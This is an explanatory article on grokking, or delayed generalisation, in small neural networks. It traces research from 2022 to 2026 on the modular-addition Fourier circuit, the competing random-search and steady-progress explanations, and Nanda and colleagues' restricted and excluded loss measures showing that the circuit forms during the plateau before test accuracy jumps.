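# Grokking and circuit formation: why it matters that the generalising circuit forms before test accuracy rises

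## What grokking is and how a network learns to add modulo a prime

Grokking, also called delayed generalisation, is when a neural network fits its training examples early but does no better than chance on new examples for a long time, then starts to answer those correctly too, often abruptly. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. Someone who watched only the network's scores before the improvement would have little reason to keep training it and no warning that it was about to acquire an ability.

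### Some terms from training

A neural network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's answers on a set of examples, the training data, closer to the correct ones. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Researchers use separate examples, the test data (many papers call them validation data), only to check how the network handles inputs it did not train on.

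Accuracy is the share of examples that the network answers correctly. Loss depends on the probability the network gives the correct answer. It is high when that probability is low and close to zero when the probability is close to 1. Loss can therefore change a lot while accuracy stays the same.

A network that does well on its training data but badly on test data has overfitted. The extreme case is pure memorisation, where the network reproduces the training answers but is useless on any other input. Weight decay, a common countermeasure, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight then stays large only if updates from the training data keep counteracting the shrinkage, so when two solutions fit the data equally well, training tends to move towards the one with smaller weights.

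### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described the effect in *Grokking* in January 2022, having presented an earlier version of the paper at a workshop in 2021. They trained a network on some of the entries in a small table of an operation on two inputs, and the network had to fill in the rest. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so that 90 + 10 gives 3. Others used the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which mathematicians call S5, with the rule "do one rearrangement, then the other".

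The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4 or that the symbols stood for numbers. Multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) is therefore the same task as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, because every non-zero remainder is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents.

The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, but it had only two layers and about 400,000 weights. In the best-known run, it learned division modulo 97 from half of all possible equations (4,656 of 9,312). Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become near-perfect. Test loss rose over most of that plateau, which would usually mean the network was getting worse.

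Power and colleagues deliberately made this run extreme, switching off weight decay and allowing ten times their normal number of steps to show how late generalisation can begin. Their standard set-up included weight decay, with which the network needed less than half as much training data as with most of the other changes they tried.

The amount of data matters just as much. On the S5 task, with 25 to 30% of the table available for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. The time to fit the training data hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plentiful data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained on only 20% of the pairs modulo 97 because larger shares removed the delay in their experiments.

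Model size also affects whether a network groks. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and found that the smaller ones often generalised with no delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set. Of 17,360 runs, 13,407 showed some delay (sometimes of a single epoch), 3,583 showed none, and the rest ended without a clear result. Grokking therefore happens under certain conditions, which a researcher who wants to study it has to choose.

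The networks generalised even though they had enough capacity to memorise their training data. Power and colleagues replaced the answers in up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, and the networks still reached 100% training accuracy, wrong answers included. Up to about 1,000 such errors did little damage to generalisation. The networks could therefore have kept a perfect training score without ever generalising. On one of the more complicated formulas, they didn't generalise within the training time allowed, at any share of the data up to 95%.

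### When does the delay begin and end?

Researchers measure the delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy, but they use different thresholds. Power and colleagues recorded the first step at which each accuracy reached 99%, as did Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) used 99% for training and 95% for testing in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, and Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used 100% and 95% in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*.

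Some of these choices have practical reasons. Song and Ye set their test threshold at 98%, just below the 99% they required in training, because some of their networks hovered above 98% for many epochs and they did not want to count these as grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% on three evaluations in a row, since accuracy can cross a threshold repeatedly at high learning rates (large training steps). Definitions also differ on whether the delay is a difference or a ratio. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, uses a ratio, the time to generalise divided by the time to fit, and notes that the result depends on the threshold.

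The length of the delay depends on which test accuracy counts as generalising. In a single run reported in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026), a small network learning addition modulo 17 fitted its training data at about step 400. It passed 50% test accuracy at about step 7,000 and 90% at about step 10,500, so the delay was about 6,600 steps by the first threshold and about 10,100 by the second. The measured time of memorisation also depends on how training accuracy is scored. Song and Ye normally scored it during each epoch, with dropout active (dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training). When they scored it after the epoch with dropout off, the measured time their networks took to memorise random answers was 2 to 14 times shorter.

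The choice of threshold doesn't put the existence of grokking in doubt, because no reasonable threshold would close the gap between fitting the training data and generalising. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers all fitted their training data within 250 steps, and those that generalised reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. In twenty runs on S5 by Jeong and colleagues, every network had fitted the data by step 390, but test accuracy took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps to reach 95%. The threshold matters more for claims that an internal change came before the jump in test accuracy. In Kim's run, a signal that appeared at step 8,000 would come before the jump if the threshold were 90%, but after it if the threshold were 50%.

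### Addition on a circle

Power and colleagues also plotted the output-layer weights of their networks trained on modular addition, and some of the plots showed the numbers arranged in a ring. A ring suits the task because modular addition works like a clock face. On a clock with seven hours, starting at 3 and moving on 5 places leads past the top and round to 1.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network can calculate with such a ring and traced when the circuit that does this appears during training. A circuit is a set of weights and activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes for a given input) that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In*, the essay that helped establish the term, defines a circuit more strictly as a subgraph of the network, made up of features (directions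 in the space of a layer's activations) and the weights that connect them. A generalising circuit computes the rule of the task, so it also works on inputs outside the training data. The memorising circuit is whatever part of the network reproduces the training answers without computing the rule.

To add two numbers a and b modulo a prime P, the generalising circuit first turns them into the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/P for a frequency k. The frequency is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind round the circle. The network's first layer represents a by the pair cos(wa), sin(wa) and b by the pair cos(wb), sin(wb).

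The middle layers then combine the two inputs by means of the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These formulas need products, but a network layer mainly computes weighted sums. Mehendale and Chopra used a simple network in which the products are easy to trace because each hidden unit squares its input. One unit squares cos(wa) + cos(wb), which gives cos²(wa) + cos²(wb) + 2 cos(wa) cos(wb). A second unit squares cos(wa) − cos(wb), which gives the same expression with a minus sign before the last term. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels the squares and leaves 4 cos(wa) cos(wb), a multiple of the product needed. In the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, the attention mechanism, which multiplies one set of activations by another, and the layer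 after it compute the products approximately.

Finally the readout, the last linear layer, gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a fixed c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights, so this step is an ordinary weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of P, which means c is the correct answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

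Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. The basic angle is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. For the input 3 the cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434; for the input 5 they are −0.223 and −0.975. The first identity gives

(−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.623

and the second gives 0.782 in the same way. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1 on the circle. The score of c = 1 is therefore 0.623² + 0.782², which is 1 up to rounding. The candidates 0 and 2, its neighbours on the circle, each score 0.623, and the other four score below zero. The network answers 1.

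### Why one frequency is not enough

With P = 7, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the runner-up. This lead shrinks quickly as P grows, because neighbours on the circle get closer together. For P = 113, the prime that Nanda and colleagues used in their main experiment, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores 0.9985. Choosing a different frequency changes which wrong answer is the runner-up, but not the size of the lead. A lead of 0.0015 is enough to pick the right answer in exact arithmetic, but the loss depends on how large the lead is. To increase it to 10, the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 6,500, which requires large weights, and weight decay penalises those.

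Adding several frequencies together is more efficient. Each frequency gives the right answer its highest score, but the wrong answers that score almost as high differ from one frequency to the next. The table gives the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7 at each of the three distinct frequencies for that modulus.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
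| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The lead grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 3.5 with all three, and no wrong answer remains a near miss.

A network does not need every frequency to get most of this benefit. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five of the 56 available for P = 113: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 places away from the right answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, which nearly cancels the 0.998. With equal weight on all five frequencies, that candidate totals about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

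The circuit handles all 12,769 pairs of inputs with the same few sines and cosines, so it works as well on pairs that were absent from the training data as on those that were present. Memorised answers are no use for the absent pairs, but the two methods can score equally well on the training data, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. The same flat curves would fit a network that made no progress until it found the rule by chance, and one that built the rule gradually while still relying on memorised answers. According to Jeong and colleagues, what the network does during the plateau was still the most basic open question about grokking in November 2026.

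## Random search or steady progress: the first explanations, 2022

Within months of the paper by Power and colleagues, researchers had proposed both kinds of explanation for the plateau, chance discovery and gradual progress.

### A random walk among solutions

Beren Millidge suggested the first explanation in *Grokking Grokking* (2022), a blog post he labelled speculative. A network with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples in infinitely many ways. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and if the network is large enough, the points with zero training loss form a connected surface. Training first descends to an arbitrary point on this surface, probably one where the network fails on new inputs.

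From there the training data hardly pull the weights in any direction. But most training runs calculate each step from a small random batch of examples, and the differences between batches keep nudging the weights. The network drifts across the surface and may, much later, enter a region where its weights match the true rule. Millidge used the same idea to explain why weight decay helps: if the generalising regions lie among small weights, weight decay leaves less of the surface to explore.

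He also expected networks with too few weights to get stuck, because their solutions would form isolated regions. Song and Ye's small transformers don't fit that expectation well, since they often generalised with no delay.

The simplest mathematical version of the idea gives training the same small probability q of finding a generalising solution at every step. If T is the step at which it succeeds, the probability that it is still searching after t steps is

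P(T > t) = (1 − q)^t

The average wait is 1/q steps. For a run that has already searched for s steps without success,

P(T > s + t, given T > s) = (1 − q)^(s + t) / (1 − q)^s = (1 − q)^t

which is the same as for a run that has just begun. Such a wait is called memoryless. With q = 1/10,000, about 37% of runs are still searching after 10,000 steps, and on average they need another 10,000. A network about to succeed looks no different from one with a long wait ahead, so no internal quantity trends towards the solution, and the time already spent is no guide to when to stop.

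The memoryless formula simplifies Millidge's proposal, because a wandering network will reach a generalising region sooner from some positions than from others. The formula is a good approximation only if the network explores its surroundings quickly and the generalising region is very small.

Memoryless waits also vary widely. About a tenth of runs would succeed within the first tenth of the average wait, and 5% would need more than three times the average. Measured delays vary less. In the twenty S5 runs by Jeong and colleagues, the slowest network took about six times as long as the fastest. Twenty memoryless waits would fall within a range that narrow only about once in 10,000 attempts. This is strong evidence against the formula, but it doesn't rule out a random walk that has to cover some distance first, which would also produce few early successes.

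### What moves the weights?

Millidge returned to the idea in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023). He acknowledged that the original post had not explained why a random walk should lead to better generalisation and then stay there, given that networks that have grokked rarely lose the ability again. He suggested two reasons why the walk would favour flat regions of the loss surface, which he expected to generalise better. Noise moves the weights further where the surface is sharply curved, so they tend to settle where it is flatter. Flat regions also take up much more of weight space.

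However, grokking does not require batch noise. Nanda and colleagues trained on the whole training set at every step, which removes the random differences between batches, and their networks still grokked after about 10,000 epochs.

Later theory showed how the weights could keep moving without noise. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that with a small weight decay λ, the weights first settle quickly where the training loss is flat, then begin a slow drift after a time of order 1/λ. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, described this drift as shrinking the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. The network moves across the surface Millidge imagined, but in a definite direction.

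Truong and colleagues tested whether this shrinkage matters by preventing it. All three of their unmodified runs grokked, but none of the six in which they froze the size of the weights or intervened on weight decay did. They also derived a formula for the delay:

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

Here V_mem is the size of the weights when the network has fitted its training data, V* is the size at which it generalises, η is the learning rate and κ is a constant for the architecture. The formula's predictions were off by 18 to 23% on average, depending on the set of runs. If the waits were memoryless, no formula could predict individual runs this accurately.

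Some researchers still explain grokking by chance. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a network can sit in a dip in the loss surface until batch noise carries it over the surrounding barrier. They trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights. From random starting weights, it found the best solution in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a worse solution, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then left abruptly. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, as the physics of escape over a barrier predicts.

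The experiment shows that noise can produce a long plateau and a sudden improvement. But the researchers had to build the trap deliberately, and their linear network could not memorise its noisy training data. Noise also does not easily explain grokking in the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained, which had no batch noise to move them over a barrier.

Noise and steady movement can also act together. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) models the distance r of the weights from a reference point as

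dr = [−κr + ε(p − 1)/(2r)] dt + √ε dW

where κ sets the strength of the inward pull, ε the strength of the noise and p the number of dimensions, and dW is a random increment. The delay is the time r takes to fall from its value at memorisation to a lower value at which the network generalises. Two identical runs would have different delays, yet r would still carry information about the remaining wait. Random variation between runs is therefore not enough to establish that the search is memoryless.

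### Hidden progress on sparse parity

The main evidence for steady progress came from a different task, sparse parity. Barak and colleagues trained networks on it in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Each input is a list of n numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the numbers at k fixed positions. The network has to discover those positions. With k = 3, for example, the answer might be the product of the 2nd, 7th and 11th numbers.

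The task seems to offer no partial credit. Someone who knew all but one of the relevant numbers would have only an even chance of guessing the answer, because the last number can flip it. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly, as one would expect if the network were trying combinations at random.

Barak and colleagues showed that training nevertheless favours the relevant positions from the start. Their argument uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight and so determines the next training step. For a single unit that has equal weights on all n inputs and is active when most of them are +1, the gradient for the weight on input i depends on the average of (correct answer × input i) over the examples that activate the unit.

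If input i is relevant, multiplying the correct answer by it cancels it, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If input i is irrelevant, multiplying by it gives a product of k + 1 inputs. Whether most inputs are +1 correlates more strongly with a product of fewer inputs, so the weights on relevant inputs receive a larger gradient. Mathematicians call these correlations Fourier coefficients, and Barak and colleagues called the difference between them a Fourier gap.

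With 51 inputs, of which four are relevant, the correlation has a magnitude of about 0.0023 for a relevant input and 0.00015 for an irrelevant one, so the gradient is about 16 times as large for a relevant weight. Both correlations are tiny compared with the variation between individual examples. Detecting a correlation c takes roughly 1/c² examples, which is about 190,000 for the larger one. With only two relevant inputs, the larger correlation is 0.11, and about 80 examples are enough. Each step adds a little to the relevant weights, but accuracy stays at chance until they are clearly larger than the rest.

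In the experiments, training time grew roughly as n^O(k), a power of n whose exponent is proportional to k. That rules out a blind search through all subsets of the inputs, of which there are more than 2 quadrillion for n = 51, but not a search confined to subsets of size k. There are only 249,900 ways to choose four inputs from 51, and the number of such subsets also grows as n^O(k).

Other results count against random search more directly:

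- Runs did not get lucky early, although memoryless waits would include many early successes.
- The starting weights influenced how long a run took, which they could not do if every step were a fresh draw.
- Wider networks did not learn faster in the way that many independent searches running side by side would.

Barak and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" for a quantity that is calculated from the state of training and helps predict how long success will take. By definition, a memoryless search has no progress measure. For sparse parity, they used the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which grew while loss and accuracy were still flat. Nanda and colleagues later used the term for measures that change smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and are causally linked to it.

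Most of these experiments used new examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise and the plateau appeared in the training loss as well. Barak and colleagues also produced grokking by reusing a limited set of examples. But their theory was about how a network finds the relevant inputs, and it didn't explain how a transformer moves from memorised sums to the circuit for modular addition.

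### Structure in the embeddings

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied the embeddings in a simplified network that learns addition. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input symbol. This network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 from the training data will also answer 5 + 9 correctly, even if it has never seen that pair.

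The four embeddings in such a case form a parallelogram. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues counted how many of the possible parallelograms were present, and could closely predict accuracy on the full set of sums from the embeddings alone. They also derived a simplified equation for how the embeddings move. It predicts that the embeddings gradually approach an orderly arrangement, at a speed they called the grokking rate. For the numbers 0 to 9, this rate is probably zero if the network trains on less than about 40% of the pairs, and above that it rises with the amount of data.

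This theory supports steady progress, but the researchers' observations of a transformer didn't settle the question. While the network was overfitting on addition modulo 53, plots of its embeddings showed no structure, and the circle appeared in them as test accuracy became perfect. The researchers noted that such plots can miss structure, so the circle might have begun to form earlier.

### Slingshots

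*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) describes generalisation as arriving in bursts caused by instability in training. The researchers trained transformers on modular division without weight decay, using Adam, a common training method that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. The networks fitted their training data by about step 300. The readout weights then grew rapidly until the training loss spiked, after which the weights levelled off and began to grow again. Test accuracy started to improve only after 100,000 steps, typically around these spikes. Raising ε, a small constant that limits Adam's step size, to 10⁻⁵ removed the spikes, and the network failed to generalise even after 500,000 steps.

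The internal features changed little while the readout weights were growing, but changed quickly around each spike. That suggests progress in steps, but slingshots are not a general explanation of grokking, because Thilak and colleagues also obtained similar generalisation much sooner with weight decay and no clear slingshots.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer rounds the gradient for the correct answer to zero once that answer's score leads the others by about 16. Adam's record of recent gradients then shrinks, and when the missing gradient returns, Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a step about 50 times larger than in the previous epoch. Calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

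These accidents can still help a network without weight decay. Liu, Cao and colleagues found that in modular division, each spike came with a rise in test accuracy. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto and colleagues (2025) suggested that spikes help by moving the network away from the state in which rounding stops it from learning.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected the rounding error directly. With weight decay, the corrected networks learned addition modulo 31 faster on all five random seeds and averaged 100% test accuracy, compared with 94% for the uncorrected ones. In one task without weight decay, a spike cut the uncorrected network's test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected network reached 85%.

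### A test that could separate the explanations

To find out which explanation applies to a grokking transformer, researchers had to measure the generalising circuit itself at many points during the plateau. The size of the weights is too indirect a measure, because weights can shrink whether or not a circuit is forming. For modular addition, the circuit uses only a few frequencies, so researchers can measure how much those frequencies contribute to the network's answers. Under a memoryless search, this contribution should show no upward trend before the jump. Steady progress should make it grow throughout the plateau, and slingshots should make it grow mainly around the spikes. Nanda and colleagues devised two measures of it: restricted loss, which keeps only those frequencies in the network's outputs, and excluded loss, which removes them.

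## The 2023 measurement that placed circuit formation before the jump

Both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished circuit uses. So Nanda and colleagues first trained a network until well after the jump and worked out how it did addition. They then looked for the same mechanism at earlier points in training.

### The network and its training

The main network was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Its input was three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), and it gave its answer at the equals sign. The network represented each symbol as 128 numbers. Four attention heads, which pass information between positions, combined information about a and b. A layer of 512 neurons then processed the result, and the readout scored the 113 possible answers.

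The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, about four times as long as the network took to grok, and each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. At these settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per epoch, so a weight that receives no gradient updates from the training data shrinks by almost two-thirds in 1,000 epochs.

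### Evidence for the circuit in the finished network

The timing result depends on a correct account of the mechanism, so Nanda and colleagues first had to show that the trained network adds by moving around a circle.

They started by taking a Fourier transform of the embeddings, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies had any real strength. If the network had stored an arbitrary code for each number, all 56 would have appeared in similar amounts. The later parts of the network used five of the six, and the researchers called these five the key frequencies.

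The neurons showed the same pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. (A formula that explains 100% of the variance predicts every value exactly.)

Ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, accounted for almost all of the weights between the neurons and the scores. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activation. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores (113 candidates for each of the 12,769 pairs).

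A network could contain these waves without using them. To rule this out, the researchers removed parts of the computation and measured how the loss changed, a method called ablation.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

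Without the ten directions, the network's loss was higher than ln 113, or about 4.73, which is the loss of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability. Removing any one key frequency from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not increase it.

The ablations therefore show that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the network to do the task. Discarding everything except the key frequencies also cut the loss by 70%, which shows that some activity outside the circuit still slightly disturbed the finished network's answers.

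### How restricted and excluded loss work

Nanda and colleagues turned the ablations into measures that they could apply at any point in training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network all 12,769 pairs and record its 113 scores for each.
2. For each candidate answer, arrange the scores in a grid with a row for every a and a column for every b. Use a Fourier transform to rewrite the grid as a sum of 12,769 wave patterns, each the product of a wave in a and a wave in b.
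3. For restricted loss, keep only the constant pattern and the 20 patterns that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies (four products for each of the five frequencies, as in the angle-addition identities). For excluded loss, remove the key frequencies and keep everything else.
4. Turn the remaining patterns back into scores and calculate the loss.

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with only the generalising circuit, and excluded loss measures how well it would do without that circuit. The researchers expected memorised answers to be spread thinly over thousands of wave patterns, so that removing the few patterns at the key frequencies would hardly affect those answers.

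"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" calculates excluded loss, the loss with the circuit's contribution removed, on the training data only. Memorised answers don't help on unseen pairs, so on the test data this loss would be high throughout training, whether or not the circuit had formed. On the training data, it stays low while the memorised answers are enough by themselves and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

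A simplified example shows how both measures can change while the training loss stands still. Suppose that on each training pair, the memorising circuit puts the right answer m points ahead of every wrong one, and the generalising circuit adds another g points. The three losses are then

training loss = ln(1 + 112e^−(m + g))

excluded loss = ln(1 + 112e^−m)

restricted loss = ln(1 + 112e^−g)

| Lead from memory (m) | Lead from the circuit (g) | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
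|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.73 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.56 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 20 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.73 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Training loss depends only on the correct answer's total lead over the other answers, so it cannot show which circuit provides that lead. A rise in excluded loss alone would show only that the memorised answers had weakened. If training loss stays flat while excluded loss rises, something else must have taken over from memorisation. That must be the key frequencies, because they are the only thing removed when excluded loss is calculated.

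On an unseen pair, the memorising circuit doesn't help the right answer and may favour a wrong one, so a five-point lead from the generalising circuit may not be enough. Restricted loss removes this interference, which is why it can improve before test loss does.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to divide training into phases. They also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the frequencies. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and here it is high when a few frequencies have most of the strength in the network's weights.

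| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | settles slightly lower |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |
| Gini coefficient | almost flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

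During memorisation, excluded loss fell with training loss, so the network was learning its training answers without the key frequencies. This also supports the assumption behind excluded loss, because removing those frequencies did not stop the network from giving the memorised answers.

Circuit formation lasted 8,000 epochs, almost the whole plateau. Training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose smoothly, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with calculated ones. Because the total size of the weights was falling, the researchers suggested that weight decay drives the change. The generalising circuit needs smaller weights to reach the same training loss.

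The jump in test accuracy came in the cleanup phase. Excluded loss had stopped rising by then, so the training answers already depended on the generalising circuit about as much as they ever would. Weight decay now quickly removed what remained of the memorising circuit, which had still been interfering with the answers to unseen pairs.

These curves are evidence against a memoryless search. They don't fit an explanation based on slingshots either, because the change was smooth and many of the one-layer networks grokked without any slingshots.

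### Was the circuit formed before the jump?

Nanda and colleagues wrote that the circuit forms "well before" grokking. Whether the curves support this depends on what counts as formed.

The circuit had begun to form by about epoch 1,400, when excluded loss started to rise. Test loss dropped some 8,000 epochs later. The five cosines in the network's scores also grew stronger gradually.

By the time of the jump, the network could no longer do well on its training data without the circuit. Excluded loss rose gradually, so no single epoch marks this change, but it had levelled off by about epoch 9,400, at the end of the plateau. The curves therefore show a shorter gap between this stage and the jump than between the start of the circuit and the jump.

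However, the circuit was not fully formed when the plateau ended. Restricted loss started to fall only during the plateau, its curve bent again when grokking began, and it continued to fall throughout cleanup. The Gini coefficient rose most sharply during cleanup, as the network concentrated on fewer frequencies. The researchers described cleanup as the point at which a "completed" circuit displaces the memorised answers, but by their own measure the circuit was still improving.

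An incomplete circuit can still give correct answers, since accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer scores highest, not on how far ahead it is. During training, the network was more accurate when the researchers kept only the five key frequencies. The circuit could therefore answer unseen pairs correctly before the whole network could.

The bend in restricted loss also suggests that cleanup is not the only reason the jump is sudden. Nanda and colleagues speculated that the parts of a circuit reinforce each other. Accurate sines and cosines are of little use while the layers that combine them are poor, so early improvements barely lower the loss and the gradients are small. As each part gets better, improving the others lowers the loss more, and progress speeds up.

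Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, later found a similar gap between useful internal features and correct answers, without relying on the frequencies of a finished network. They trained 20 one-hidden-layer networks on addition modulo 31. At intervals, they fitted a new readout to the hidden features using only the training pairs, then tested it on unseen pairs. They never put this readout into the network, so it did not affect training.

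The new readout reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The hidden layer therefore held the information needed to generalise, but the network's own readout was not yet using it well. This happened between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window the researchers had chosen before starting the runs. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout, and training loss varied by less than 8%.

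They also measured how much of the variation in the hidden features depended only on the sum a + b. This share rose from about 2% to 12% over the window, and by the end every network had passed 90% accuracy on unseen pairs. Even an ideal network of a related type, whose hidden units square their inputs, would reach only 40%. So the features were useful long before they had a tidy structure.

Unlike in the 2023 experiment, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used training steps of a fixed length, apart from weight decay. Such steps keep moving the weights even when the gradient is tiny, which may make hidden progress more likely. They found a similar pattern in one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 89 and 113, using a new readout that also filtered the features by frequency. In those runs, training loss rose while accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%.

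### Other seeds, primes and amounts of data

Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other random seeds, which change the starting weights, and found the same phases as in the main run. All four networks learned the same type of circuit but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Restricted loss always began to fall before test loss. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each.

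The two-layer transformers grokked to some degree, but slingshots disturbed their curves. The researchers plotted excluded loss for only one of these networks and reported that the loss changed fairly smoothly before the jump, as in the main run.

The results for other primes depended on the amount of data and the strength of weight decay:

- **Modulo 109:** the networks behaved in the same way as the main one.
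- **Modulo 53:** the networks never generalised with the original weight decay of 1, but grokked when the researchers raised it to 5. There are only 2,809 possible pairs, which makes memorising them cheap.
- **Modulo 401:** with 30% of the pairs, about 48,000 examples, the networks generalised immediately at every weight decay from 0.3 to 8. With 5% or 10% of the pairs they never generalised, and with 20% they again did so immediately. The researchers found no setting that produced a delay.

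The share of training data had a similar effect modulo 113. The networks grokked with 30 to 50% of the pairs, generalised at once with 60% or more, and failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs with 10 or 20%.

The networks that generalised without first going through a plateau still built and used the circuit. The sum of cosines explained at least 91% of the variance in the scores in every run with between 40 and 90% of the pairs, except the 80% run, where it explained only 64%. With this much data, test loss no longer lags behind training loss, but both still drop sharply some way into training. This again suggests that cleanup does not fully explain the jump.

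In a comparison run without weight decay, the network memorised its training data as before, but excluded loss did not rise and test loss did not fall. Excluded loss therefore doesn't rise simply because training continues after memorisation. The researchers concluded that the generalising circuit probably did not form at all. They plotted this comparison for only one seed. It also doesn't establish that weight decay is always necessary, since Power and colleagues and Thilak and colleagues both observed grokking without it.

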